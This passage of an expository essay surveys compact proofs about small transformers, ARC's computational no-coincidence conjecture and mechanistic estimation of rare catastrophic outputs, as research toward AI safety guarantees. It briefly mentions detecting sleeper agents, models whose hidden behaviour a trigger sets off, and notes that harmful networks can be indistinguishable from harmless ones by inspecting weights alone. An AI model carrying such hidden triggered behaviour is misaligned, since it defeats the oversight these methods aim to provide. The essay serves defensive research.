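To get below v³, a program can't examine every combination of three numbers, but it can use the fact that the weights fall quickly for numbers below the maximum. The program chooses a gap g and, for all numbers at least g below the maximum, assumes the most harmful attention and the most harmful row of C that any of them could have. It counts a sequence as wrong if any number other than the maximum is less than g below it. If g is the same in all cases, the remaining sequences make up about ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of the total, which is 94% for g = 2 and 72% for g = 6.

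One version, "low-rank QK", also avoids computing the table A in full. A is the product of four matrices: an embedding of the last number, the head's query and key matrices, and an embedding of all the numbers. Since A depends almost entirely on t, the product of one column and one row approximates it closely. The singular values measure how much each such product contributes. The first is about 7,800 and the second is about 13.

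The program splits each of the four matrices into one or two column-row products and a remainder. Every term that contains a column-row product is cheap to compute, which leaves only the product of the four remainders. Because the attention weights depend only on differences within a row of A, it is enough to bound how far two entries in the same row of this leftover product can differ. The program multiplies the first two remainders into a matrix L and the last two into a matrix R, and then uses

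(LR)ᵣᵢ − (LR)ᵣⱼ ≤ Σₖ |Lᵣₖ| · (largest entry in row k of R − smallest entry in row k of R).

For the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the right side is at most 5.67. This is less than 7, the amount by which A typically increases when t increases by one, so the gap g can stay fairly small.

The table shows the trade-off between length and tightness, averaged over the models.

| Strategy | Operations, K = 4 | Proved accuracy, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Proved accuracy, K = 20 |
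|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% (exact) | 2¹⁴⁸ | not feasible |
| Three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Gap, full table A | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Gap, low-rank QK | 2²² | 67.5% | 2²⁴ | 54.7% |
| Gap, A never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2²⁴ | 32.2% |

The last two strategies save operations only when the vocabulary is large, and with 64 numbers they are no shorter than the one above them. All the gap strategies still multiply out the table C, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with fewer operations, even though its function is easy to describe.

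Some of the tightness comes from careful algebra. Suppose a program needs the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y and y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising the two terms separately gives −10, because each term uses a different y. Moving the part that depends on y from one term to the other removes this error. Without this step, the third strategy in the table would give a proof of only 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%, and the proof would be about as long.

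### Errors that cancel without a short proof

The four remainders look like random noise. Their product is small because most of the random terms cancel, but a program that doesn't multiply them out has to allow for all the terms adding up. The inequality above doesn't account for this cancellation. For example, if L has the single row (1, 1) and R has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), then LR is (1, 1). Its entries are equal, but the bound on their difference is 2.

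Each multiplication that the program avoids makes this worse. The following figures are for the same closely studied model:

| What the program computes | Bound on the difference | Equivalent steps in t |
|---|---|---|
| The full product of the remainders | 1.85 (true value) | 0.3 |
| L and R, but not LR | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Row-by-row bounds, with no products | 97 | 14 |
| One overall size (Frobenius norm) per matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

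If the error is worth 14 steps, the program must use a large gap. With g = 17, only about 32% of sequences remain, close to what the last strategy in the first table proves. An error worth 390 steps makes the bound useless, since t can take only 64 values.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise and consider it a key challenge for the method. A sum of 32 random terms of size 1 is typically about 6, but the worst case is 32, and each further layer can widen this gap by a similar factor. They speculate that many networks have no short, human-readable reason why the errors stay small. For this network, multiplying the matrices does give a moderately short proof, but that isn't possible in a deep network with nonlinear layers. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates that assume the errors cancel.

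### Average accuracy and safety

A lower bound on average accuracy is a much weaker claim than safety on every input. The 95.3% bound allows for errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. An adversary who chooses the input would choose one that the model gets wrong. If a single wrong answer counted as unsafe, most of these models would probably have no safety proof, because they make mistakes.

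The proofs work case by case, so they also show that the network is right on every sequence in the cases that pass. For the gap strategies, these are the sequences where the maximum is well above the other numbers. An operator could rely on the network for these sequences and use another method for the rest. But the proofs don't cover the sequences where the maximum is close to another number, and in a control task such close decisions may matter most.

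### Modular addition and permutations

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. It adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, so 58 + 3 gives 2. They found that the neurons approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)),

over a full circle of angles φ, for a few frequencies k. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, so the error is that of a standard numerical integration.

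A program can bound this error in time proportional to the number of weights, without trying all inputs. The bounds range from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the true errors are only 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because, again, they ignore cancellation. Errors from regions where the rectangles are too dense partly offset errors from neighboring regions where they are too sparse, and Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to account for this. Their bounds cover only this part of the computation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

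In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. Because of symmetry, running the idealised network once is enough to check it on all 14,400 input pairs. The program then bounds how far the real network deviates from the idealised one. This takes 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair.

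The program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and nothing useful for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where it failed departed from the explanation in specific ways. A program based on an earlier published explanation proved nothing for any network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the explanation may be correct but its translation into a bound too pessimistic.

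### Larger models

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers at once as combinations of a few features. The error bound passes from layer to layer as

εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l),

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can stretch a difference. If four layers could each stretch differences tenfold, an error at the start would grow 10,000-fold. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer but none for the whole model. The paper also reports early signs that strong interactions between features could help to detect sleeper agents, models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. That would be a detection method and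 not a proof of safety.

Other work reaches larger models by proving narrower claims. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a mechanism that chooses the right closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model. The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts and takes 67 seconds. But Somani first had to rebuild the model by removing its normalisation layers and replacing attention heads with short programs, and the proof doesn't apply to the original. For a similar task with brackets, the extracted mechanism was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

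In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) left the language model unchanged and bounded how far an interpretable stand-in for one layer can differ from that layer on inputs near a given sentence. Special training cut the bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also certifies mechanisms in pretrained transformers only near a given input.

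None of these papers gives a compact proof of a safety property, or a useful bound on the overall performance of a large language model. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes a clear gap between mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees.

### Does understanding make the proof short?

These results can be read as showing that understanding a network's mechanism makes a short proof possible. The best evidence is the permutation study, where the same program succeeded or failed on networks of the same design, largely according to whether the explanation fitted them. Gross and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern among proofs that replace A with a single column-row product, where the bound was tighter for models in which A was closer to such a product.

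They also report that proofs with less "unexplained dimensionality" tend to be shorter. This result is less convincing, because that quantity counts what the proof must still enumerate, so it correlates with proof length partly by definition. Short proofs also don't always require insight into a mechanism. For the linear cart, solving the Lyapunov equation automatically gives a three-number certificate.

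The other interpretation is that the method works because the task is so simple. Gross and colleagues say they chose the simplest setting for testing whether anything could beat brute force. Finding the largest number needs little more than one column and one row of attention scores, and modular addition and permutations have exact mathematical descriptions. Recognising faces or writing text may have no comparably simple mechanism.

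The two readings are compatible. The experiments are good evidence that knowing a simple mechanism shortens the proof, but they can't show how often trained networks have one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the missing assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it. Even if it is true, a proof must still bound the noise that the explanation leaves out, which was already the main difficulty in the small transformer.

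## A random reversible circuit and the no-coincidence conjecture

The proofs about the small transformer were loose because a proof has to allow for errors that in practice cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, studies a weaker kind of evidence than proof that might be short more often. Its most precise statement of the idea is a conjecture about logic circuits, which it formulated in 2023 and published in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

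### A property that almost no circuit has

Each gate in a reversible circuit permutes its possible inputs, so the circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs. A reversible circuit on 3n bits permutes the 2³ⁿ strings of that length. It has ARC's property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 1 there are eight strings, and P requires the four that end in 0 to go to the four that end in 1. A random permutation is equally likely to send those four inputs to any of the 70 possible sets of four outputs, so it has P with probability 1/70.

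For larger n the odds are far worse. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random permutation sends each of them to an output that ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. About 2ⁿ such cases are expected, and the probability of having none is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have P, for an obvious reason. A circuit that negates every bit, for example, turns a string ending in n zeros into one ending in n ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has a reason of some kind, and that the reason fits into a short text. In exact terms, there is a polynomial-time program V that reads a circuit C and a text π, called the advice, such that

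- for every reversible circuit C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C gives V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π gives V(C, π) = 1.

A random circuit here has n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n wires at random among n gates, and each gate is a random choice from the 40,320 permutations of the eight three-bit strings.

ARC's first version of the conjecture was about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. It was unsatisfactory because deep random circuits often compute a constant anyway, and because V could ignore the advice and run C on a few random inputs. Such spot checks do not work for P because, in a typical circuit with n = 100, only about one in 10³⁰ of the relevant inputs violates P.

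### Why the conjecture does not need NP = coNP

Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard. Given any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a new circuit whose 3n bits are split into n-bit blocks x, y and z. The new circuit leaves every bit unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. If V accepted only circuits with P, the advice given to V would be a short proof that D never outputs 1, and NP would equal coNP.

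ARC believes that NP ≠ coNP, so its conjecture allows V to wrongly accept circuits without P, as long as V accepts no more than 1% of random circuits. V could accept every circuit of the flipping kind just described, whether or not D ever outputs 1, because random gates almost never produce that arrangement. The advice would only have to identify the arrangement.

Another of ARC's examples shows why V may accept circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Of the 2ⁿ possible inputs to the scrambled part that end in n zeros, about one should produce an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is 1/e, or about 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have P. If no short text distinguishes them from the rest, V must accept the rest too, and most of the circuits of this kind that it accepts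 will lack P. Accepted advice is therefore evidence that the circuit has an unusual structure that could give it P, rather than a certificate in the sense used so far.

The conjecture may be hard to prove or disprove. ARC considers it very likely that fewer than 1% of random circuits have P. If so, NP = coNP would make the conjecture true, and a disproof would therefore also prove NP ≠ coNP. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance.

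### Coincidences and reasons

The case for the conjecture rests on Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up 10% of the decimals of π, but mathematicians believe it, because a share of 11% would need a reason and nobody sees one. The reason can be a heuristic explanation rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians can explain this heuristically, but when ARC wrote, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

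Whether a coincidence is outrageous depends on how many chances it had to occur. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers give the example that ten bits can specify about a thousand statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no particular reason. The same reasoning applies to circuits. For n = 10, there are more than 10^6,000 circuits of ARC's kind, so even if the probability of having P is 10^−445, a great many should have it by chance. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, but the probability drops to about 10^−455,000, so not even one should have P by chance. The argument works only for large circuits, which is enough for a conjecture about polynomial growth.

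ARC also generated small random circuits with P and found that the reason they had P was obvious from looking at them. This is modest evidence for the conjecture, because random sampling mostly finds the simplest ways to have P, while the conjecture covers every circuit with P, including any designed to hide the reason.

The principle has been proved in one simpler setting, a random graph with three groups of n vertices, where each possible edge between groups is present with probability around 1/√n. Such a graph typically has on the order of n^1.5 triangles. A linear-time verifier doesn't have enough time to count them, but given suitable advice, it can accept every graph with substantially more than n^1.75 triangles and still reject almost all random graphs. ARC researchers found the proof unenlightening and turned to circuits as a richer setting.

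### Doubts about the conjecture

An ARC researcher in the same discussion says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter cites Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and expects some of these statements to look like coincidences. ARC replies that V only has to distinguish circuits that might have P from random ones, not check proofs. The commenter answers that any system for weighing heuristic arguments will also miss some cases.

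A related objection is that many facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation that confirms them. For example, the only way to explain why an arbitrary program is still running after 15,000 steps may be to run it. ARC's counting argument is a good reply, because such facts are seldom surprising enough to need a reason. But it does not show that the reasons for surprising facts are always short. Gowers's principle sets no limit on their length, while the conjecture requires polynomial length. The assumption that these reasons are short seems to me the weakest step in the case for the conjecture.

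The conjecture's relevance to trained networks is also uncertain. A trained network has a far lower error than random weights would give, and ARC infers from its principle that this too must have an explanation. The inference is by analogy, since the conjecture covers only one property of one kind of circuit. A commenter suggests that the explanation might be little more than a huge compressed table of facts with many special cases. ARC accepts that its explanations would contain learned regularities, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Such an explanation could account for low error on the training data but still reveal little about dangerous inputs unlike any in that data.

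The conjecture also implies only that advice exists, not that anyone can find it. Even so, ARC says in the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that its confidence in its overall research agenda depends partly on the conjecture.

### Raising the 99%

A forum user, glauberdebona, argued that under an extra assumption the 99% can be brought arbitrarily close to 100% among random circuits that lack P. A circuit is a false pass if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice. An input that violates P, together with the advice, is short evidence of a false pass, so recognising false passes is an NP problem. Recognising circuits that lack P is NP-complete, so some polynomial-time translation f turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false pass.

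The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice. A circuit with P is not a false pass, so f(C) also has P, and the new verifier still accepts C. It accepts a false pass only if V also wrongly accepts f(C). The extra assumption, Reduction-Regularity, is in effect that V rejects f(C) for at least a fixed share of false passes. If that share is one half, ten rounds reduce false passes from 1% of circuits to about 0.001%.

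Each round can make the advice longer and the verifier slower. If f squares a circuit's size, ten rounds raise that size to the power 1,024, which is still polynomial but useless in practice. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that he did not see why the assumption should be true.

### Random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for neural networks that could replace reversible circuits. Such networks must behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Using an approximation for large widths, they showed that deep networks with suitably scaled random weights behave this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero over a standard normal input.

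ReLU fails this test because its average is about 0.4. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between their neuron values rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers and eventually approaches 1, so a very deep ReLU network hardly distinguishes its inputs. If we subtract 0.4 from ReLU, the correlation instead falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 and eventually approaches zero.

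Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for networks with n inputs, n outputs and the activation function tanh, which also averages to zero. The supposedly rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. As written, this property does not appear to be rare. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network has one such input on average, and if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none. V could not accept all of these networks and still reject 99% of random networks. Applying the property to only the first n/2 outputs would repair the statement, because a random network would then have it with probability about exp(−2^(n/2)).

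Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version of the conjecture is true. They note that their networks' outputs are less independent than those of random reversible circuits, except perhaps when the networks are exponentially wide. The networks are also untrained, so they provide a baseline for comparison but no direct evidence about trained networks.

### From proofs to estimates

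ARC's current work estimates a number, such as the probability that a network does something catastrophic, instead of deciding whether a property holds. It relies on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from its known structure and treat the parts as independent unless an argument shows a connection between them. This allows errors to cancel.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Without further information, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. An ideal estimator's estimates are always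 consistent with the proofs it has been given, but any new argument can change them until the proofs are complete.

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, set a standard for such estimates, the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that reads the weights, an explanation π, a context c and a tolerance ε. For any weights, some π at most proportional to them in length should make the estimator meet three conditions:

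- it takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples;
- it is mechanistic.

The context is a part of the input that varies from question to question. Without it, π could simply state the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, while a simple structural argument suggests an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the tested inputs as 1 and keeps the structural estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

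The potential advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with probability one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three failures separately takes about three million. But if the failures are not independent, and one hidden cause produces all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

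In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC describes how this could make AI systems safer. Developers would watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure as advice, and use the weights and advice to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They would then train the network to lower that estimate. Winer wants to collect the advice during training because cryptographic results show that some harmful networks cannot feasibly be distinguished from harmless ones by examining only the finished network.

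Much of the plan is still missing. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into advice. ARC also needs a way to describe real-world inputs and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* expresses doubt that anyone can decide how much effort to spend explaining each part of a model, though according to a later reply, the newer plan no longer requires this.

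### A result for untrained networks

The clearest success so far is for random ReLU networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates means, variances, correlations and their higher-order counterparts layer by layer. For example, if a neuron's input is standard normal, its ReLU output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and the algorithm uses these values in its calculation for the next layer.

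For networks of width n and fixed depth, the time the algorithm needs to reach an error of about ε grows like n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With the computation needed to draw N samples, it also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events, as low as 1/(100N), to within 30%, whereas N samples would usually contain no such event.

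These error bounds are averages over random weights, and the method's running time grows faster with depth than that of sampling. Training is the harder problem because it creates the structure that the advice would have to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other random problems, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. None of these problems involves learned parameters either. A safety proof for a network built from the formula would also have to show that the share of satisfying assignments is zero, which an estimate that it is tiny does not prove.

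ARC also hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal test. The squared error of random sampling falls like 1/N after N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum of its squared errors over all N is finite. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a formal version of this conjecture. They verified the counterexample in Lean. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they call it only a small setback for the principle, but a formal definition of "mechanistic" now looks less likely.

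### What the estimates cannot guarantee

Unlike a certificate checker, ARC's estimator may have to use advice without verifying it. Neyman and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps an especially unlucky one. Someone observing the training could record that this happened, but could not give a short proof of it from the finished weights. They expect that requiring the estimator to verify such advice would multiply its running time by roughly the size of the network. For one of the aircraft networks, which has 13,305 parameters, that is a factor of more than ten thousand.

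The accuracy guarantee is also an average over contexts and, in the version meant for trained networks, over the randomness of training, so it can fail for a particular network. Random sampling is safer in this respect because its confidence bound holds for whichever network one tests. Even a correct estimate that catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹² under normal use would not prove that catastrophe is impossible.
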